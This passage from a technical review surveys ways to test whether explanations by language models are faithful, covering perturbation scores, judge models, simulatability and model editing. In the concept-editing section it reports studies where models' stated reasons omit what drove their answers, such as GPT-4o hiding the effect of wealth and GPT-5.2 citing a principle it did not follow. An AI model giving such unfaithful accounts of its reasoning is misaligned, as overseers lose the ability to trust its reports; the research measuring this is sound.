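| Random | −0.244 (0.408, 0.652) | −0.107 (0.472, 0.579) | −0.180 (0.420, 0.600) |

String matching ranks sixth of eight by entailment, second by cosine and first by log-likelihood. For Gemma-2-9B, the measures disagree even more sharply about the model's own ratings of the facts it had used, which had the largest gap of all by entailment (0.289) but a negative gap by cosine (−0.065). The paper concludes that ESCI beats the explained model's own ratings under entailment. This is true for Llama but not for Gemma, where ESCI's gap was 0.228.

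#### Why matching words did well

The paper attributes the high cosine gaps of string matching and LIME to shared words. If the target sentence is "She was born in Leeds in 1931", string matching selects the facts that contain "Leeds" and "1931". A model given only those facts will probably write a sentence with the same words, and a model that doesn't get them won't, so the best match has a higher cosine in the first case than in the second. The paper explains the log-likelihood results similarly, since wording copied from the prompt keeps the original tokens probable.

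String matching may have found the right facts, in which case the high scores are not the artefact this explanation takes them to be. The models had instructions to restate a list, so a fact with the same name and date as a sentence is very likely its source. The paper also uses string matching as an approximate ground truth elsewhere. If so, the log-likelihood scores of 0.922 with the selected facts and 0.197 without them are about what a good attribution should get, and the entailment gap of 0.060 is the result that needs explaining.

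The paper calls entailment its gold standard because it tolerates rewording and can combine information from several sentences. It also uses only entailment to assess methods with access to the model's probabilities or internal states, since a method fitted to log-likelihoods would have an unfair advantage in a test based on them. These are sensible reasons to prefer entailment, but they don't show that it measured the right thing here. On the entailment score, a version of LIME that uses the probabilities had a gap of 0.149 with Llama, compared with 0.131 for the text-only version.

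The formula may be part of the problem because it drops the neutral score. Suppose the new biography doesn't mention a birthplace, and the entailment model gives a probability of 0.95 to neutral, 0.04 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction. The formula returns 0.04/0.05 = 0.80, so the claim about Leeds appears to have survived even though it is missing. If the entailment and contradiction probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.20. A missing claim can therefore get almost any score. This could explain why the entailment scores after removal are between 0.42 and 0.54 for every method except random selection, even for string matching, where the removal took away most of the sentence's probability.

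### When the model already knows the answer

The paper instead explains the scores after removal by models' ability to write plausible text from memory. Suppose the list contains the fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If the evaluator removes this fact, the model may still include it in the text, having learned it in training. An attribution that names this fact as the source then gets a poor comprehensiveness score.

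The score doesn't show that the attribution is wrong. The model may have copied "Warsaw" from the list the first time and recalled it from training the second time. As with "superb" and "magnificent" in the film review, either source is enough, but here the evaluator can't delete the one in the model's parameters. Removing a fact from the prompt tests whether the response needed it, and a model can use a fact that it didn't need. Telling the model to use no outside knowledge helps only if it follows the instruction.

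Memory affects sufficiency less directly. If the model would write the target sentence from the person's name alone, almost any selection that includes the name looks sufficient. The gap between the two scores then shrinks, however good the attribution is.

The log-likelihood score partly corrects for memory by subtracting the value for an empty prompt, but it becomes unstable when the model predicts the target sentence well without the facts. If the sentence has a log-probability of −22 with no facts and −20 with all of them, the gap is only 2 nats, so a shift of 1 nat changes the score by 0.5. An evaluator can avoid most of the memory problem by using invented people, or by first checking what the model writes when the prompt contains only the name. Reporting all three entailment probabilities would also help, because the probability of entailment should stay high after removal if the model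 answered from memory, while the probability of neutral should be high if the new biography omits the claim.

### Judge models and the answerability test

With a judge model, the evaluator defines what counts as a change. The prompt contains both responses and a question, such as "Do these two answers recommend the same dose?" The judge can then ignore differences in wording and compare only the doses. A different question, such as "Do these answers have the same tone?", tests a different property of the same pair. This is useful when the user cares about one property of a long response, but it makes results hard to compare, because two papers that both report a judge's verdict may have used different questions. The judge can also be wrong, so an evaluator should at least test it on identical responses, paraphrases and responses with one reversed claim before relying on it.

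Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a judge for a different purpose in their work on Noiser. Their answerability test doesn't compare two responses. It checks whether another language model can guess the output from the words that an attribution ranks highest:

1. Add up the attribution scores of the tokens in each word.
2. Keep the top half of the words in the prompt.
3. Give these words to the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and ask it to predict the missing word.
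4. Count how often the judge gives the right answer. This is the answerability rate.
5. For the prompts it got right, add up the attribution scores of the words it saw. This is the answerability score.

If the prompt is "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a judge that sees "LeBron", "James" and "sport" will easily answer "basketball". The test applies only to prompts where the output is a single meaningful word. To use it for paragraphs, an evaluator would have to ask the judge for a whole response and then choose a way to compare it with the original.

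The test measures what the judge can infer, and the judge may use information that the explained model didn't. Suppose a small model completes the sentence with "basketball" after almost any name, because that word often followed "plays the sport of" in its training data. A faithful attribution would rank "plays", "sport" and "of" highest, but it would fail the test if the judge guessed "football" from those words. An unfaithful attribution that ranks "LeBron" and "James" highest would pass. Such cases are more likely because the judge is larger, with 70 billion parameters compared with 0.5 to 9 billion for the explained models.

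Ghasemi Madani and colleagues present answerability as a measure of plausibility, a substitute for asking people whether the highlighted words make sense. If the evaluator gave the same words to the model being explained, the procedure would become a sufficiency test.

The answerability score is also higher for attributions that concentrate their total score on the top-ranked words. Two attributions that rank the words identically give the judge the same input, so they have the same answerability rate. But if one puts 90 percent of its total score on the top half of the words and the other puts 60 percent there, the first gets a higher answerability score, even though the judge's answers don't show which distribution fits the model better.

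### Adding one "not"

Suppose the original response is "You should take this tablet with food." One perturbation changes the response to "You should not take this tablet with food," and another changes it to "Have this tablet with a meal." The table compares each new response with the original. The entailment and judge rows show what an accurate model would return.

| Comparison | "You should not take this tablet with food" | "Have this tablet with a meal" |
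|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Entailment | 0 | 1 |
| Judge: is the advice the same? | No | Yes |
| Judge: is the subject the same? | Yes | Yes |

Both overlap scores rate the reversed advice as closer to the original than the paraphrase is. BLEU penalises the added "not" more than ROUGE-L does because the word interrupts several sequences. The reversed advice matches the original on 7/8 of its single words, 5/7 of its pairs, 3/6 of its triples and 2/5 of its four-word sequences. ROUGE-L can skip the extra word and still match all seven original words in order.

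In a longer response, the reversal hardly changes the overlap scores. If the original has 100 words and the new response only adds "not" in the middle, BLEU is 0.97 and ROUGE-L is 0.995. An entailment model that tests each of eight sentences separately would score seven at 1 and the reversed one at 0, for an average of 0.875, and the individual scores would show which sentence had changed. A judge model would return a clear "no" if the evaluator had asked about food, but the evaluator would need to know beforehand which claim matters.

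An attribution that correctly identified the words behind this advice would therefore score 0.005 for comprehensiveness with ROUGE-L, 0.125 with averaged entailment and 1 with the judge.

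## Testing explanations that the model writes in prose

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a student. Plan a weekend in Lisbon for me." The model suggests a hostel, picnics and a free museum, then explains, "I chose cheap options because you're a student. I left Sunday afternoon open so you wouldn't feel rushed, and I kept the tone friendly."

A removal test doesn't work well on this explanation. The prose doesn't rank the parts of the prompt, so the evaluator has no order in which to remove them and can't draw a perturbation curve. The evaluator can test the first reason by deleting "I'm a student" from the prompt, but can't test the other two by deletion, because the second is a goal the user never mentioned and the third describes the style of the response.

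### The case against perturbing the input

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper, argue that perturbation tests don't suit self-explanations at all. They take three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests and argue that language models break each of them:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But even a single model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same prompt.
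- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But deleting a comma can change a language model's answer.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from memory. Some models still predict a sentiment after the evaluator has removed every word that expresses one.

They add that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, and that edits written by a language model may contain patterns the tested model can exploit.

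Most of these objections apply equally to tests of attributions, and evaluators can partly address them by sampling several responses or comparing each edit with harmless rewordings. The objection specific to prose is that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. A model can use a fact from the prompt that it could also have recalled, as in the earlier example of Marie Curie's birthplace. An explanation that cites this fact can therefore be faithful even if the answer survives the fact's removal, although Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that such an explanation is unfaithful.

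They propose judging a self-explanation by whether it helps people make decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so evaluators still need a way to measure faithfulness.

### Editing the concepts in the prompt

An evaluator can test a reason like "because you're a student" by editing the concept it refers to, whatever words the prompt uses for it. *Walk the Talk?*, by Matton and colleagues, develops this into a full method for multiple-choice questions:

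1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the age and gender of two job candidates.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The evaluator estimates how far each edit shifts the answers.
5. The second model checks how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.

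The causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average shift over its alternative values $c'$:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the chosen answer, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the edited question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman 74 percent of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it picked the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70 percent of the time. This shift gives a divergence of 0.42 nats, but none of the model's explanations cited gender.

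The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between each concept's causal effect and how often the explanations cite that concept. Estimates from fifty responses are noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size, so the answers to one question help improve the estimates for others.

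The table shows their results for a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is "generally incompetent". Each cell gives the causal effect, then the share of explanations that cite the concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
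|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. When the edit removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training makes the model avoid judging people by social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

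The individual effects are more informative than the score. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 even though its explanations almost never cite wealth, which has the second-largest effect. Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 must come from differences too small to show in the table and from the other questions in the dataset.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that this order could easily be wrong. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34.

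The method answers part of the position paper's objection because its edits keep the text readable and it samples many answers. It can also reveal omissions because it tests concepts the explanation leaves out. It can't test the claim that the model left Sunday afternoon open to avoid rushing the user. Adding "I like a busy schedule" to the prompt would show whether the model follows that preference, but not why it originally left the afternoon open.

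The formula also requires a fixed list of answers. For a Lisbon itinerary, the evaluator would have to replace $Y$ with a measure of how the text changed, such as Rauba and colleagues' effect size or a judge's verdict.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

Another approach is to test what a reader learns from the explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads the model's answer and explanation, predicts how the model will answer a related question, and gets a point if the prediction is right.

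For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

A language model writes the related questions, known as counterfactuals. Annotators then decide whether the explanation logically implies an answer to each one. If it doesn't, the question is not simulatable and they discard it. Precision is the share of the remaining questions $C^*$ on which the inferred answer $h(x')$ matches the model's real answer $o_{x'}$:

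$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the simulatable questions. It is high if the explanation applies to many different cases.

On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so these explanations often misled readers. Precision also had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations.

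Chen and colleagues distinguish simulatability from faithfulness because a faithful explanation, such as a copy of the model's weights, may be unreadable. Conversely, an observer may predict the model's answers correctly from general knowledge, so high precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

### News summaries and medical suggestions

A prediction of a model's yes/no answer is either right or wrong, but a reader can't predict a paragraph word for word. For example, if a model says that its summary covers the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but thousands of different summaries would fit that prediction.

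Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore predict pieces of content instead of whole texts. GPT-4 Turbo splits each explanation $e$ into small units $a$, such as "the key event" or "a quotation". A new input $x'$ counts as simulatable if it contains every unit, and precision is the share of units that appear in the model's new output $M(x')$:

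$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{a \in e : a \in M(x')\}|}{|\{a \in e\}|}$$

Suppose an explanation lists the key event, a quotation, the number of people affected and the next steps. If a new article contains all four and the model's summary includes three, precision is 0.75.

For medical suggestions, the units are either patient details from the explanation, which have to appear in the new question, or suggested actions, which have to appear in the new answer.

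The model wrote a chain-of-thought explanation before its output and a post-hoc explanation after it. For each task, the human evaluation used 15 explanations of each type, with three new inputs per explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| | Post hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
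| | Post hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Summarising mostly requires finding the important parts of a document. Medical advice depends on what the model has learned about symptoms and treatments, and one new detail can change it. For example, a model might tell a user with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the question also mentions a supplement, it might tell the user to stop taking it.

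However, the experiment doesn't isolate this difference. The summarisation prompt required abstract explanations and warned of heavy penalties for being too specific. Most news summaries mention the key event regardless of the explanation, so high precision is easy to reach. Medical explanations had to be specific and were harder to process. GPT-4 Turbo split 96 percent of the news explanations correctly but only 57 percent of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the required details.

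As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation while it wrote the new output, and precision rose to 1.00. This suggests that the low medical scores are not due only to matching errors. The check doesn't show that readers learned anything from the news explanations that they couldn't have guessed.

The simulatability rule also prevents the test from removing a reason. The Lisbon prompt without "I'm a student" would not count as simulatable, because a unit of the explanation is missing. The evaluator can only check whether other students also get cheap plans. If the model suggests cheap plans to everyone, the explanation gets perfect precision even though being a student made no difference.

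### How much the explanation adds

Comparing predictions with and without the explanation shows how much it adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

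If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33 percent. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

The tests covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, an original and a related one. Most of the related questions were real entries from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five models, some of which were also among the 18, made the predictions.

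Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The average NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 percent, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8 percent.

In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and wrote that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Some failures are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, but the measured value was 35.6 percent.

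Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, this reduced the NSG from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, the largest drop for any family. They take the difference as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But explanations by other models still provided about 90 percent of the gain, so most of the gain may come from having any sensible reason for the answer.

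In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern. They gave a predictor the model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the answer to another. They also turned attributions into sentences to compare them with self-explanations on the same scale. The table gives the range of gains in exact matches across three models.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
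|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence by attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most important word by attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Llama's chain of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points in guessing Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in guessing those of the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

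The outputs in both studies were short. Mayne and colleagues' models chose between two answers, and Hong and Roth's answered in a few words or indicated that the passage had no answer. Even answers this short can be ambiguous to score. Hong and Roth report both exact matching and a score based on shared words. If the model's answer is "1263" and the predicted answer is "in 1263", exact matching counts this as an error, while the shared-word score is 0.67.

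Other recent work also avoids long outputs. The predictor in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) chooses a single letter, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the lack of generative tasks as a limitation. Mayne and colleagues call the extension to free text an open problem.

### Comparing a predicted response with the real one

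To apply the prediction test to the Lisbon itinerary, the evaluator could delete "I'm a student" and ask an observer to write the plan the model will now produce. The evaluator then has to compare the observer's plan with the model's, and must again choose between embeddings, word overlap, entailment and judges.

Almost any two plans for a weekend in Lisbon will have similar embeddings. Suppose an observer predicts the model's plan, and the prediction has a cosine similarity to the real plan of 0.84 without the explanation and 0.86 with it. Using these cosines in place of accuracy gives an NSG of 0.02/0.16, or 12.5 percent. But if two real responses to the same prompt have an average cosine of only 0.90, a prediction can't be expected to do better than that. With 0.90 as the maximum, the NSG is 0.02/0.06, or 33 percent.

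Chen and colleagues suggest having the observer pick the real response from a set that includes fakes. The observer's answer can then be marked right or wrong again, but the difficulty of the test depends on the fakes. If the real response is a cheap plan for Lisbon, anyone can rule out a plan for Porto. If the fake is another cheap plan for Lisbon, the observer has to rely on the explanation's claim that the model chose cheap options because the user was a student.

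Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reduce a long response to one yes/no behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and the behaviour was misstating the range of numbers the function returns. The model did this in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead. The predictor must say whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is "yes" if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved by at most 15.

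This test works for open-ended prompts and accounts for random variation, but it ignores everything else in the response. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable behaviours, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor edit. The test therefore covers mainly large effects with a clear cause, and many influences on a long text may be smaller.

They also checked whether models have special knowledge of themselves, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. This differs from Mayne and colleagues' finding, but their experiment tested explanations in prose rather than trained yes/no predictions.

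Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about the effects of edits were often wrong.

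## Whether the metrics agree, and what would validate one

If every output score ranked explanations in the same order, evaluators could use the one that takes the least compute, but earlier results are mixed. In the JoPA experiments, five measures ranked the attribution methods in the same order. In the biography experiment, string matching ranked anywhere from first to sixth depending on the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scores more systematically in their work on MExGen, an attribution method for summaries and for answers based on a document. Unless stated otherwise, their figures below come from the 2025 conference version, which covers more models than the 2024 preprint.

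### Six scores for the same response

MExGen removes parts of the document and measures how the output score changes. It starts with whole sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. One version, C-LIME, removes at most three parts at a time and fits a linear model to the results. Another, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing a part together with its close neighbours. Both versions can use any of these scores:

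- **Log-probability:** the average log-probability of the original response under teacher forcing.
- **Cosine:** the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two responses, with the same small encoder as in the ConceptX experiment.
- **BERTScore:** token matching between the two responses.
- **Entailment:** the log-odds that each response follows from the other.
- **BARTScore:** the probability that a separate language model would write the original response if it received the new one as its input.
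- **Summarisation score:** nearly the same calculation as BARTScore, adapted from a software library.

Only the log-probability score needs the probabilities of the model being explained. The table shows rank correlations between attributions made with different scores, where 1 means an identical order. The news results use C-LIME on DistilBART, a small summarisation model. The question results use L-SHAP on Flan-T5-Large, a general model with 770 million parameters.

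| Score | News: correlation with cosine | News: correlation with log-probability | Questions: correlation with cosine | Questions: correlation with log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Summarisation score | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.46 |

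The five text-based scores agree fairly well with each other, but none of them agrees well with log-probability. Part of their agreement may be an artifact, because all five compare the original response with the same new one, which the model generates greedily from the shortened document. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a removal can change which one the model picks and lead it to write something different, so all five scores fall together. The log-probability score doesn't use the new response, so this change doesn't affect it.

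Rank correlation can also make the disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose one attribution gives four words the scores 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both attribute nearly all the importance to the first word, but their rank correlation is only 0.2 because they order the other three differently. The cosine similarity between the two lists is almost exactly 1.

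C-LIME showed a similar pattern on the question data. The rank correlation between log-probability attributions and the others was between 0.37 and 0.39, but the cosine was between 0.82 and 0.86. The answers in that data are short, so a few words of the document probably received most of the weight. On the news data, the cosine was only between 0.58 and 0.72, so the attributions disagreed more about which parts of the document mattered.

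### Judging an attribution by a different score

Suppose that removing "cold" from a prompt lowers the cosine similarity by 0.12 and the log-probability by 0.2 nats, and that removing "sea" lowers them by 0.05 and 0.9 nats. A method that measures cosine similarity ranks "cold" first, and one that measures log-probability ranks "sea" first. If an evaluator then removes each method's top word, the first method scores better on cosine similarity and the second on log-probability. These tests repeat the methods' own measurements, so neither result shows which word influenced the response more.

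ConceptX, ContextCite and JoPA all had this advantage in some of their tests. Greedy decoding makes it stronger. If deleting a word happens to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, the attribution gives that word a high score. When the test deletes the same word, the model usually produces the same changed response, so an accident is counted as evidence for the attribution.

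Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the effect by cross-evaluation. Using DistilBART and 1,000 news articles, they made attributions with each of the six scores, removed the highest-ranked parts of each article until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and tracked the change in log-probability, BERTScore and the summarisation score. They repeated this with L-SHAP and on the question data.

Attributions generally did best when they were evaluated with the same score used to produce them. In the preprint, Monteiro Paes and colleagues had claimed this only for log-probability and BARTScore, not for BERTScore. They didn't use cosine similarity to evaluate attributions in the published comparison. But it produces almost the same rankings as BERTScore, so a method that optimises cosine similarity very likely has the same advantage when evaluated with it.

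Monteiro Paes and colleagues' other main finding is that log-probability attributions did well under all three evaluation metrics, so they recommend using log-probability when the evaluator has access to it. The low correlations in the table make this finding more convincing. BERTScore is closely related to the score used for cosine attributions, but not to log-probability. Log-probability attributions may do well because log-probability is sensitive to small shifts that a regenerated response often hides. The size of their advantage is hard to state because the paper reports these results only as curves.

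When log-probability isn't available, they suggest BERTScore as the closest substitute, with cosine similarity about as good. However, a correlation of 0.58 is not very strong.

#### How much a matched score can add

An experiment with self-explanations suggests that a method's lead can depend considerably on whether it makes its attributions with the same score used to test them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 to list the parts of an article that mattered most to their summaries. They compared these lists with C-LIME's attributions by the area under the perturbation curve, where higher is better. C-LIME made its attributions with the same score that the evaluation used.

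| Model and articles | Score | C-LIME | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, short summaries (XSUM) | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite, short summaries (XSUM) | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite, CNN and Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite, CNN and Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek, CNN and Daily Mail | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

C-LIME's area is about twice that of Granite's own list by log-probability, but only about a quarter to a third larger by BARTScore. Granite made its list without optimising either score. The results support the claim that C-LIME finds influential text, but they don't show how much of its lead would remain on a score it had not optimised.

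Using the same score to produce an explanation and to test it doesn't guarantee a better result. PartitionSHAP, an older method that explains log-probabilities, did worse than C-LIME in a test judged by log-probability, even when C-LIME had used BERTScore. How a method chooses and combines its removals can therefore matter more than which score it uses.

#### Reading a cross-evaluation

Suppose an evaluator uses each of three scores to make a set of attributions, then judges each set with all three scores. The figures below are invented, and each is a share of the best result in its column.

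| Attributions made with | Judged by cosine | Judged by log-probability | Judged by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Entailment | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

It is fairer to compare two sets of attributions with a metric that produced neither than to average each set's scores without the matched results. Scored by entailment, the cosine attributions get 0.90 and the log-probability attributions get 0.88. The average reverses that order, with log-probability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.80. It favors log-probability because that metric is the strictest in the table, and leaving out the matched results means that only its own attributions aren't scored by it.

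Entailment isn't neutral either. On the news data it correlated at 0.84 with cosine and at 0.55 with log-probability, so it probably favours the cosine attributions. Cross-evaluation reduces circularity only to the extent that the scores are independent, and it can't detect an error they all share. For example, if removing a sentence makes the document confusing and the model writes something odd as a result, every score may show a large change.

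### What practitioners found convincing

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company. Participants saw news articles and DistilBART's summaries, with highlights on the text that each method scored as important. Of the participants, 57 percent said the BERTScore attributions better explained how the model had generated the summary, and 35 percent chose the log-probability attributions. When asked which they preferred, 64 percent chose BERTScore and 31 percent chose log-probability.

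This differs from the automated comparison, in which log-probability attributions performed best. Participants also judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two performed about equally in the automated tests.

The participants had to guess which passages DistilBART had used, most likely by looking for text that resembled the summary. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, so its attributions may simply match these guesses better. A log-probability attribution might instead highlight an odd phrase that led the model to choose a particular wording, which could look wrong to participants even if it were correct.

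Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perceived fidelity, but argue that the participants' expertise makes their judgements better. Expertise may help people notice implausible explanations, but they can't tell from expertise what a model did with a particular article. For the same reason, the study doesn't support the paper's suggestion that evaluators may sometimes lose nothing by having only text. The study shows that people liked the text-based attributions, which is evidence about plausibility. It used ten articles, so the result could also depend on which ones the researchers picked.

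### Editing a model to know its reasons

Cross-evaluation and surveys don't compare a metric with a known answer. In their 2024 position paper, Amara and colleagues propose building test sets around decisive words. For example, they pair the unfinished sentence "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" with a version that replaces "loving" with "strict". The next word should depend on this adjective, so a good explanation should rank the adjective highly.

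This design relies on people to choose the decisive word, and they may choose wrongly. The model might write "stubborn" in both cases because it associates stubbornness with grandmothers. An evaluator therefore has to check that the replacement changes the model's output. Even if it does, the result shows only that the adjective mattered, not that it mattered more than every other word.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test faithfulness metrics by editing the model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one version of the model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good metric should score that explanation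 higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

They call the share of such pairs that a metric gets right its diagnosticity:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon') \in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(\varepsilon) > \mathcal{F}(\varepsilon')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the metric, $Z$ is the set of pairs, $\varepsilon$ is the explanation that matches the edited model and $\varepsilon'$ is the one that doesn't. A metric that gives random scores without ties gets 0.5.

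The experiment covered four tasks:

- **Fact checking:** yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogies:** the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and the edit determines whether Paris is still a capital or only a city.
- **Counting:** the model counts the fruits in a list after an edit has turned a grape into furniture and a countertop into a fruit, so the total stays the same.
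- **Multi-step questions:** the edit changes one fact in a chain of reasoning but preserves the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for prose explanations. Several alter an explanation that precedes the answer (by replacing it with ellipses, cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it) and measure how the answer's probability changes. Another, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B.

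| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with ellipses | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Cut short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

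No metric was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, with a significant result in five of the eight columns, but its best score was only 0.609. Replacing the explanation with ellipses worked well for one model on fact checking but got most pairs wrong for the other. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. The metrics did not clearly improve with larger Qwen models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

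#### How far to trust the edits

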